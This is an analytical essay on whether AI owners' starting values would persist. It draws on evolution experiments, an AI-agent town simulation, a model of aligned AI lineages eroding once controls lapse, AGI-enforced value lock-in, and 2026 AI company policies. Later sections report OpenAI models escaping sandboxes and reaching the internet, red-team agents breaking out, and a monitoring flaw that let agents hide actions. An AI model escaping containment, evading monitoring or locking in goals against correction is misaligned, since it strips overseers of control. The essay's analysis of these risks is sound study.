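The researchers began with twelve populations that shared a common ancestor and had adapted separately to living on one sugar, glucose. The twelve differed widely in how well they coped with another sugar, maltose. From each, the researchers founded three new populations, and they kept all thirty-six on maltose for 1,000 generations. This design separates the effects of adaptation, chance and history. Improvement shared by all the populations is due to adaptation. Differences among three populations with the same founder must come from chance, since their ancestry and surroundings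 were the same. Differences between the descendants of different founders, beyond what chance would produce, are due to history.

The researchers measured fitness as how fast a population reproduced in competition with a standard rival. The populations became much more alike in fitness, largely losing the advantages and handicaps they had started with. In his dissertation on the same experiment, Travisano (1993) reported that adaptation contributed almost five times as much to final fitness as ancestry did, and ancestry three times as much as chance. Ancestry and chance had a much stronger influence on cell size, which was only weakly connected with fitness.

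Each population can stand for a separate world, and the twelve founders for twelve different sets of first owners. If the first owners decided everything, the worlds would end up as different as they began. The experiment suggests that whether differences last depends on the trait. A preference for forests over hospitals probably doesn't affect an owner's growth, since either can cost the same, so it should persist as cell size did. Generosity uses up resources that could buy machines. Unless something offsets that loss, the worlds should converge on whatever level of giving competition allows, whoever the first owners were. Shulman's argument about the two civilisations implies that even a wish to fill the stars with happy people can persist as cell size did, provided its holders put off acting on it until the race is over.

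Later experiments mostly fit this pattern. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed many of them and found that separate populations in the same conditions often reach similar fitness. They differ more in the traits that produce that fitness, and still more in their genes. Populations that are equally fit where they evolved often perform differently in a new environment. Ten owners who behave alike under pressure might likewise want quite different things, which would show only when the pressure eased.

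History can also decide whether a useful trait appears at all. In another experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, even after more than 65,000 generations. When the researchers restarted evolution from earlier stages, they found that the ability depended on particular earlier mutations. Blount and colleagues conclude that closely related populations usually evolve in similar ways, and that different outcomes become more likely the longer populations have evolved separately. Ten owners who use similar AI in similar markets are more like closely related populations, though a company and a state may be less so.

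The bacterial experiment is weak evidence about how fast owners would converge. Each population contained millions of cells, so luck mostly averaged out, and selection had 1,000 generations to work. If owners last fifty years each, 1,000 rounds of replacement would take 50,000 years. Ten owners could converge much faster by copying one another, but then pressure would be changing them, not selection. Blount and colleagues write that natural selection "has no clear analog in human history". The experiment is therefore better evidence about which values competition would threaten than about whether competition among ten owners would be strong enough to do so.

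### A town run by AI agents

A September 2026 simulation gives a more direct view of wealth changing hands among AI systems. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 agents, each driven by a large language model, in a virtual copy of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to one another, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set. The researchers accounted for every rupee, so they could follow money between holders.

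The study measured persistence by comparing the agents' wealth rankings at the start and the end. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. After two simulated weeks the correlation was 0.964. Only 21 per cent of agents had moved into a different fifth of the ranking, compared with the 80 per cent expected from random reshuffling. Most simulations of this kind stop after a week or two, and at that point starting wealth seemed to determine an agent's rank almost entirely.

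Four runs of twelve weeks gave an average correlation of 0.832, and each showed less persistence than any two-week run. The single run of 26 weeks ended at 0.752, with 46 per cent of agents in a different fifth from the one they started in. The starting order faded slowly, and more slowly as time passed. If the correlation had kept shrinking at its early rate, it would have reached about 0.80 by week 12 and 0.62 by week 26. One 26-week run is too little to show whether the order would eventually have lost all relation to the starting one or kept some.

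The order lasted partly because the agents did little with their money. In a small version of the Georgia lottery, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, and after 13 simulated days the recipients still had 96.7 per cent of the extra money. By the researchers' estimates, they spent 3 or 4 per cent of it, while human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. Businesses were also passive. When the number of tourists rose twelvefold, revenue grew more than fourfold, but wages hardly moved and owners changed fewer than one price in 200.

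The simulated agents are poor stand-ins for owners who want to win, because an owner who reinvests everything would not leave a windfall in the bank for two weeks. The agents were also workers and shopkeepers spending their own money, with no human owner to instruct them, and there were a hundred of them, while the main question concerns about ten. Replacing the language model changed every outcome measured, so the lack of change in the first two weeks may be specific to one model. The simulation does show that inactivity can preserve a starting order without anything protecting it, but inactivity is a much less dependable reason for persistence than secure property or an even contest.

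### Good behaviour after the controls end

Good conduct by AI systems can also be a starting position. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (draft, November 2026), Lo and Zhao model what happens when regulators or cautious developers make sure that AI systems serve people well, and then stop enforcing it.

They divide AI into lineages, groups of copies that share the same model and infrastructure. An aligned copy uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed copy uses everything to make more copies. In ordinary times, self-directed copies multiply faster. But copies that share infrastructure can fail together, and then they need people to restore them. If people mainly restore the copies that have helped them, alignment works as insurance, and selection can favour a mixture of both kinds.

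An example with invented numbers shows how this works. In an ordinary generation an aligned copy leaves two successors and a self-directed one leaves three. In one generation out of five, a failure destroys everything except some of the aligned copies, which people restore. If a fraction f of a lineage's behaviour is aligned, its long-run growth per generation is, apart from a constant,

$$g(f) = 0.8\,\ln(3-f) + 0.2\,\ln f$$

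The first term is growth in ordinary times, which falls as alignment rises. The second is survival after failures. The sum is highest at f = 0.6. A lineage with no alignment dies out at the first failure, while a fully aligned one survives but grows about 4 per cent more slowly per generation than one at f = 0.6.

Suppose controls have kept 99 per cent of AI systems fully aligned, and the remaining 1 per cent belong to the 60 per cent mixture. When the controls end, the mixture starts to gain share. If failures come as often as expected, 97 per cent of all behaviour is still aligned after 50 generations, 82 per cent after 100 and 61 per cent after 200. Someone who checked after 50 generations would probably report that the good behaviour had survived without the controls, although selection was already taking it towards 60 per cent. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, 50 generations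 would take 25 years.

The long-run level of alignment depends on people continuing to reward aligned systems. If they began to restore all copies alike, selection would favour unaligned lineages instead. Lo and Zhao think that people might well stop distinguishing between them, because telling aligned systems from others takes effort while everyone shares the benefit. Selection would also stop favouring alignment if AI systems became able to restore themselves. They conclude that alignment established under control gradually erodes unless people keep favouring it after the control ends.

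The ten owners do not face this exact problem, since they choose which systems to run. A closer parallel is an agreement requiring all ten to give a third of their output to the public. If it lapsed after thirty years, most owners might keep giving for a while out of habit or conviction. The public could wrongly conclude that it no longer needed the agreement, because only a few owners had begun to cut back and the rest had not yet been hurt by continuing to give.

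### How long someone would have to watch

In Georgia, the head start appeared to last when measured in 1850, but not when measured only among the sons in 1870. The town appeared fixed after two weeks but not after twelve. For the ten owners, we can estimate how long a record we would need to tell a lasting starting order from a slowly changing one.

In the earlier case, the keepers outgrow the givers by 1 per cent a year, while luck moves each owner's holdings by about 10 per cent a year. After ten years the keepers' edge has added up to 10 per cent, but luck alone typically separates the average giver from the average keeper by about 20 per cent, in either direction. The effect of luck adds up more slowly than a steady edge, but the edge still takes about 167 years to become twice as large as the usual effect of luck.

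An edge of 5 per cent a year would pass the same test in under seven years. If the givers kept pace with the keepers for a decade, that would therefore be good evidence against a large edge. It would be almost no evidence against an edge of 1 per cent, although the givers would lose most of their share to an edge of that size over two centuries.

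## Do owners' values last, and would different owners come to agree?

The first owners' values can decide the outcome only if those values last and the owners go on disagreeing. Givers might keep their shares but stop giving, and a record of shares, however long, would not show that change. If givers and keepers would all eventually agree, it would matter much less which of them had started with more.

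### What has changed rulers' values

Governments have often tried and failed to make their values last, and *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains why. Some fell to outsiders, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. Outsiders can also change what a government wants without conquering it. Japan had almost completely given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government then rearmed. New technology has changed values too. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people readier to accept hierarchy by bringing them together in larger groups. Rebels overthrew other governments, sometimes with help from the soldiers who were supposed to stop them.

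Death is the cause closest to the ten-owner case, where a giver may leave everything to a daughter who prefers to keep it. The evidence on how much it matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since a dictator overthrown in a coup loses power before old age can remove him.

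AI could also change its owners' values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns of "value collapse", in which people who rely on AI assistants may go from caring about many things to caring about a few that are easy to optimise. For example, an owner might ask her AI to help the public and judge its progress by the number of payments it sends. Twenty years later, she might care about that number instead of the public, even though the AI had always obeyed her.

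### A constitution with an AI to enforce it

An obedient AI does not preserve its owner's values after she dies, because it would obey her daughter as readily as it had obeyed her. An owner who wants her giving to continue after her death needs an AI that follows her recorded wishes and refuses an heir who orders something else.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, would make this possible. MacAskill condenses their argument into four steps, which he first imagines in the hands of a country, company or alliance that already dominates the world:

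1. Train an AGI until it understands the constitution, however complicated, and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. It might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police machine might follow the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building machines that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
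4. Reload the original AGI to check that the working copies have kept their goal while learning from experience.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving the job to the Supreme Court.

Storing the values is the easiest part. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error, independently of the others. A majority vote among three copies would then be wrong about three times in 10,000, and among five about once in 100,000. Voting doesn't help against a mistake that every copy shares, such as a badly chosen rule.

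Applying old values to new situations is harder. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of what they believed for us to know what they would think of a modern technology. A stored mind could answer, but it would first have to learn about the modern world, which might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies of the original, telling each about the case in a different order, and letting them debate it. Something has gone wrong if their verdicts depend on the order, or if a less-informed copy hears a fair summary of the reasoning and is sure that it breaks a rule the original never wanted broken. As a last resort, the institution could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, or halt progress in philosophy and technology altogether.

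They claim this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, they think it could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are confident about storing values and about resisting rebels and natural disasters. They are less sure that the AI's values would stay the same, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of change.

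Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if well-informed people would have been notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and would be significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still reasonably likely. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of powerful actors. These actors might have ended up adopting many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

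They prefer this to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, under which key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change", because it can be unclear who counts as able to change something. For example, an AI built to dislike a change might have the power to make it but never want to. However, their own definition treats a rash decision to lock in someone's first idea the same as a long-considered view that people are unlikely to give up. Their definition also doesn't require a single winner. If all ten owners fixed their values and kept their shares, the 60/40 split would be locked in even though nobody ruled the world.

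### Long lives, designed heirs and edited minds

An owner could also make her values last by staying alive. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and without outside interference the regime could have lasted indefinitely. Medicine that stopped ageing would also prolong a ruler's life, though it would not supply loyal copies.

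An owner who does die could choose successors who share her values. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AIs, and people can design what AIs want. He thinks parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to watch citizens designed to support him, because their support would be sincere. If moral progress depends on new generations seeing things afresh, it may also stop once each generation designs the next.

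People might edit their own beliefs and preferences too. A religious zealot could choose to be so certain that no evidence would change their mind. Some might choose a preference that includes wanting to keep it, such as the wish to obey a particular teacher and to go on having that wish. MacAskill thinks social pressure could spread the practice beyond extremists. The same tools could make values less stable in people who like novelty, since they could keep changing what they want.

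A ruler could make its power permanent in stages. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government can expect to hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure their power for the next 20 years, and use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

To reach escape velocity, a government must make each period much safer for its rulers than the last, not just longer. If each period carried a 10 per cent risk of failure, the government would have about an even chance of getting through seven periods, or some 1,300 years, and it would eventually fail. If the risk instead halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, its chance of never failing would be about 81 per cent.

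Finnveden and colleagues argue that going step by step also lets rulers spread the effort over time, wait for better technology, and decide later which values to fix. Rulers may also have a selfish reason to begin. If AI compresses decades of wars and inventions into a few years, those who only want to keep power for their own lifetimes will need far more stable institutions than today's. Once they have built those, making them last a thousand times longer might take little extra effort.

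### Who would want this, and who could do it

All these mechanisms need an owner who wants to fix some values. MacAskill thinks such owners are common, and points to rulers who tried with much cruder tools. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed it. But an owner willing to suppress rivals' values, or to bind an heir, might still refuse to bind themselves. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they couldn't change if they changed their minds.

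The mechanisms also need a long period without disruption, and the number of owners affects whether they get one. An institution that constantly tests, resets and supervises its AI will waste a lot of effort. Finnveden and colleagues say a dominant institution can bear this waste because it can stop anyone from using cheaper, less reliable AI. None of the ten owners could do that. A giver who ran all the checks would grow more slowly than a keeper who skipped them, so an owner could lose ground by keeping her values fixed, whatever they were. MacAskill thinks a single country could still fix its values within its own borders, and that they would last if it held a stable share of world power, as it could under defence dominance.

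Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 response to an earlier book by MacAskill, doubts that a long life brings stable values. He argues that firms, clubs, cities and nations can live almost indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Individuals change their minds within a lifetime, and software, which never dies, needs constant changes and decays anyway. MacAskill wanted institutions strong enough to keep competition in check while humanity reflects on its values. Hanson replies that such a central power could itself lock in the world's values, probably much faster than competition would.

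His examples are most troubling for the idea that the first owners' values last, because several of the ten owners are likely to be companies or states. The Mormon Church, for instance, kept its name but gave up a defining value. It endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. AI companies have also reversed some of their published policies.

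States' values may be somewhat steadier. *Position* (2026), a paper about whose values AI should follow, reports that values and institutions reinforce each other, and that some differences in values have outlived the institutions that first caused them. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have made some of their values last more than 250 years in recognisable form. Neither shows that a state's leaders will act on those values when they direct its AI. If a company's or state's values change whenever its leaders do, knowing which organisations start with the capacity tells us little about how they'll use it in fifty years, unless they first adopt something like the AI-enforced constitution.

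### Would reflection bring owners together?

If different owners would reach the same view after enough thought, changes of mind would do the public less harm and it would matter less who went first. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to share an accurate view of what makes the future good, and be motivated to act on it. They say a surprising number of their early readers expected this, and so thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future.

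MacAskill and Moorhouse think different owners are unlikely to come to agree. People agree today on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure malaria. Once technology has provided everything they agree on, the first might work towards undifferentiated bliss and the second towards lives rich in ambitions. Each might regard the other's ideal as nearly worthless. Some current agreement also comes from pressure to conform, as the Mormon case shows.

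People have also done little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now could diverge a lot with more of it. Two walkers who set off together in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. A reader of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a summary of the essay, pointed out that views would drift apart even if reflection wandered at random. The expected gap would then grow with the square root of the amount of reflection, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave two views about ten times as far apart.

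AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause much of today's disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough to bring people to agree, because they would start from different intuitions and choose different ways of reflecting. Many would not want the advice. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. In a 2026 discussion thread, Moorhouse described people who think a great future must carry on recognisably human values. They might see a future run by AI successors as empty even if it had involved a lot of moral reflection.

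Wealth may not make owners altruistic either. The essay puts billionaires' combined wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. It puts their philanthropy at about $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is weak evidence about owners who are millions of times richer, but it doesn't suggest that people who keep their wealth start giving it away once they have enough.

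The main argument against expecting different owners to agree is meant to apply whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do exist, they would probably strike most people as strange, and people might avoid learning them or learn them and do nothing. If they don't, nothing pulls everyone's reflection towards the same conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best, and on what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. The second part of this argument seems to me stronger than the first, because beliefs about right and wrong do move people to some extent.

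MacAskill and Moorhouse set a high bar, though, by asking whether owners would agree closely enough to reach a nearly ideal future. The public in the ten-owner case mainly needs them to agree on health, comfort and safety. Owners who disagree about what to do with distant galaxies might still agree that hospitals are good. The obstacle then is that an owner who knows this may still prefer to spend the money on himself.

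### When owners can trade

Owners who never agree may still be able to make deals. Suppose one owner wants a flourishing Earth and hardly cares about other star systems, while another wants as many machines as possible and doesn't mind where they are. The first can have the Earth and the second the distant galaxies, and each gets almost everything it wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trade is the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. AI could help by making contracts impossible to break. Their *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that such contracts could bind both parties even after both regretted them.

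Trade works best when owners want different things, or want them in different places or at different times. It does little for owners who want incompatible things and value each additional star system as much as the last. If one wants to fill the universe with happy people and the other with machines, every system one gains is a loss to the other, and the result depends on their shares. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that such preferences will become more common as people grow rich enough to satisfy all their smaller wishes. Similar aims can leave less room for trade. For example, two owners who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Some rival aims can be combined, such as when an owner who values pleasure and one who values wisdom create people who have both.

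Threats could undo the gains from trade. An owner who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a rival who does care hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that carrying out even a small number of threats could destroy most of the future's value, if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1 per cent of what it might be. He has since raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the prospect of trade and partial agreement.

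Trade can serve only the values that some owner holds. If one person in a hundred holds a certain view, and chance picks the owners, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of ten owners holds it. With a hundred owners the chance falls to 37 per cent, and with a thousand it is close to zero. The reader who raised the point about wandering views noted that a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually large share of such people, but argued that this does not make up for the risk of having none if trade lets the first few sympathetic owners achieve most of what many could. MacAskill replied that this was the argument the essay had meant to make. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* assumes certain rates of well-motivated people and of rivals who want the same resources, and estimates that adding powerholders continues to bring benefits up to about a million. If more than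 a tenth of powerholders are such rivals, a few well-motivated ones add little.

Having more owners also makes it easier to fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each owner gets 1 point from spending a unit of resources on a private project, and 0.3 points from every unit that anyone spends on a shared one, such as a restored forest. Acting alone, each chooses the private project. If ten owners agree to spend a unit each on the forest, each gets 3 points instead of 1. With three owners, each would get only 0.9, so they would keep to their private projects. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* therefore recommends spreading power widely, as long as people can still coordinate, for example through taxes. The argument fails if the owners have no goals in common.

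Owners can also bargain before they know who will come out ahead. The United States and China, for example, could guarantee each other a minimum of influence. One commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* wanted them to go further and build a single AI together, because he feared that two separate systems would lead to war, threats and a wasteful race into space. The post describes some advantages of having two, since people could compare them and the two could trade with each other. Either deal would make the starting allocation matter less, provided that both sides could check and enforce it.

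### When it matters who starts

The starting allocation matters most when owners settle their values early, keep their shares, and have incompatible goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. Under these conditions, the shares determine the outcome, not just the odds of each possible outcome.

If owners' values last but owners can trade, whether any owner holds a value matters more than how many do. One owner willing to give to the public could provide most of what people need, since feeding and housing everyone would take a small part of a vast economy. A seventh such owner would add much less.

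If owners' values keep changing and don't converge, the effect of the starting allocation fades. At the simple model's rate of 2 per cent a year, it is mostly gone within a century. If reflection leads owners to agree, the first owners matter mainly through whether they let themselves and their successors keep reflecting.

Owners might also differ in how firmly they fix their values. Suppose the four keepers fix theirs and the six givers don't, because they want to stay open to argument. Values change at the simple model's rate, but only in capacity whose owners have not fixed them. Every new keeper also fixes his values. After a century the givers' share has fallen from 60 per cent to about 18 per cent, compared with 43 per cent if nobody had fixed their values. The keepers would have gained most of the world's capacity without taking any from the givers or growing faster than them.

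## Do AI companies under the same pressure behave differently?

The first owners' values can decide the outcome only if owners who want different things also act differently. If anyone in the same position would do the same thing, as Critch expects of companies in a competitive market, it matters little whether a giver or a keeper holds the capacity. In 2026 a handful of American companies competed for the same customers, chips and investors, and their public decisions about how much risk to accept offer a partial test of whether owners under the same pressure act differently. Unlike the ten owners, these companies have AI that does not reliably obey them, and they made some of their most striking decisions in response to that.

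### Who holds AI capacity now

Strictly speaking, no starting allocation exists yet, because people still do most of the work that matters. A company's position in 2026 is a head start only if it lasts until AI takes over that work. How lasting these positions look depends on the measure used.

The lead in model quality changes often. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each language model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the top place. They typically stayed there for about seven weeks, and none lasted a hundred days. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change at the top, and some of the differences are smaller than the margin of error.

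Many of those 17 changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. Epoch AI also lists the company behind each record, and the lead passed between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nine times. The ninth change, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, was by such a small margin that it doesn't appear in another edition of the scores. OpenAI had lost the lead four times before that and regained it within three months each time. Its models were ahead on about 80 per cent of the days between February 2024 and June 2026, so the order was fairly stable despite the frequent changes.

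Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within a year. OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made $33.2 billion, while OpenAI made about $22 billion by the quarterly figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Anthropic counts the full price of certain sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* explains. This difference would account for the whole gap only if the cloud companies' cut were about a third of Anthropic's revenue.

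Sales grew at both OpenAI and Anthropic. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the companies' combined annual rate of revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Anthropic's share rose from about 30 to about 62 per cent over the same period. OpenAI could regain the lead, since it reportedly expected to reach a rate of $70 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year.

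Ownership of computing power has changed much less. The five largest cloud companies' share rose by only eight percentage points, to 71 per cent, over the seven quarters that Epoch AI examined. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, which Epoch AI notes is less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and took up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction, so few newcomers could match it.

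Computing power comes closest to capacity that an owner holds at the start. A model may lead for seven weeks, but several others soon match it, and revenue affects the allocation only once it has bought something that does work. But the owners of computing power rent much of it out. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The tenant decides what the machines do during a lease, and the landlord can choose another tenant when it ends. Google is Anthropic's landlord, its rival and one of the investors buying $26 billion of its non-voting shares.

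Leases can also move capacity quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is nearly half of the computing power xAI had at the end of 2025, although xAI is also building more. In the simple model, the lease moves a large block of capacity while both companies stay in business. Capacity moved by contract is divided into many more blocks than there are companies, which favours selection over luck.

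AI companies that rent their computing power may also end up with most of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20 per cent and grew a third faster than the rest of the world, they would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80 per cent within five. Actual growth is unlikely to be this regular, but the calculation shows how unsettled the allocation still is. A company that rented nearly all its computing power in 2026 could hold most of the world's supply when AI takes over most work.

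### A pledge that depended on rivals

The best evidence that pressure overrides an owner's preferences comes from Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safeguards for each level of AI capability. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026 it published a new version without that promise.

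The new version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several demanding safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

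Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. It argued that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the top level of security "currently not possible". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

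A company with no competitors would have the same trouble interpreting its tests. The argument that does depend on rivals is that if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would fall behind, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund regard this as the company's main justification. It matches the fearful version of the two-owner example, in which an owner prefers caution but doesn't want to be the only cautious one.

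Yet the argument also rests on Anthropic's values, because the company wants to keep pace partly so that careful developers stay at the front. A giver who stopped giving to prevent the keepers from winning would reason the same way. An outsider could not easily tell her from a giver who had tired of giving, or from one who had always wanted to build and now had a respectable excuse.

It is unclear how much the company's conduct changed, because the old pledge had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its own rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, written before 2026, extended this to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. The company did not lower any safeguard already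 in place, and it never reached a point where the old pledge clearly obliged it to stop. The rewrite is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic expected to act under pressure than of how pressure had already changed its conduct.

The blogger thezvi gives a less charitable reading in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic changed its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient. One revision fits this description, and it shows how a company under pressure can weaken a policy by changing its definitions, without openly breaking it. The old policy set a threshold at an AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is an AI that can compress two years of progress into one, and Anthropic no longer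 promises such a case. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced an expensive delay.

Competition has also strengthened safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and eleven companies have now followed. Anthropic also commits to matching a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. Companies that copy one another end up with similar policies, whatever each would have chosen alone. Williams and Freund worry that the others will now copy Anthropic's loosening of its policy but not the new reports it introduced to compensate.

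### Decisions that seem to differ

In the second half of 2026, companies took steps that competitive pressure alone would not obviously produce. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test AI. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

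That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI tightened its barriers to the internet, then had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. Eleven days is more than a fifth of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead, so the pause, though short, was a real setback in a close race.

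Anthropic stood out by giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together and committed Anthropic to providing this access without waiting for the others. By 15 October a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customers' data.

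How much this binds Anthropic is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has acknowledged the social ties. Gyges suggests that an auditor bound by the independence rules for accountants would probably have to decline the job. If Gyges is right, Anthropic promised less than it appeared to, though it still made the promise before it knew whether its rivals would do the same.

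Other companies were taking similar steps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal systems in a pilot review. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

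### Values or circumstances?

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape by one of its own models. By October it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, as part of a review that began after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Almost any company might have paused, if only to protect its reputation. The pauses would be evidence of OpenAI's particular values if a rival had carried on as before after a similar escape and under similar public attention, but the events of 2026 include no such clean comparison.

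The pauses are also weak evidence about generosity. Neither a keeper nor a giver can use a model that ignores its instructions, so a keeper who wants to build as many machines as possible has as much reason to stop one as a giver does. In the ten-owner case every AI already obeys, and owners differ only in what they ask for. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about how companies get AI to obey, so it is more relevant to the race model, where teams choose how much safety to give up, than to whether the public will receive a share of the output.

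A company can also appear to have good character because of its position in the race. An owner in the two-owner example who resists a gain of 1 point from going fast might not resist a gain of 7. OpenAI's short pauses were a fairly undemanding test. Its quarterly sales rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion in the quarter that included both escapes, although those sales came from models it had already released. Anthropic's old pledge is an even weaker test. The company's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025 while the pledge was in force, but the pledge never stopped it from training anything.

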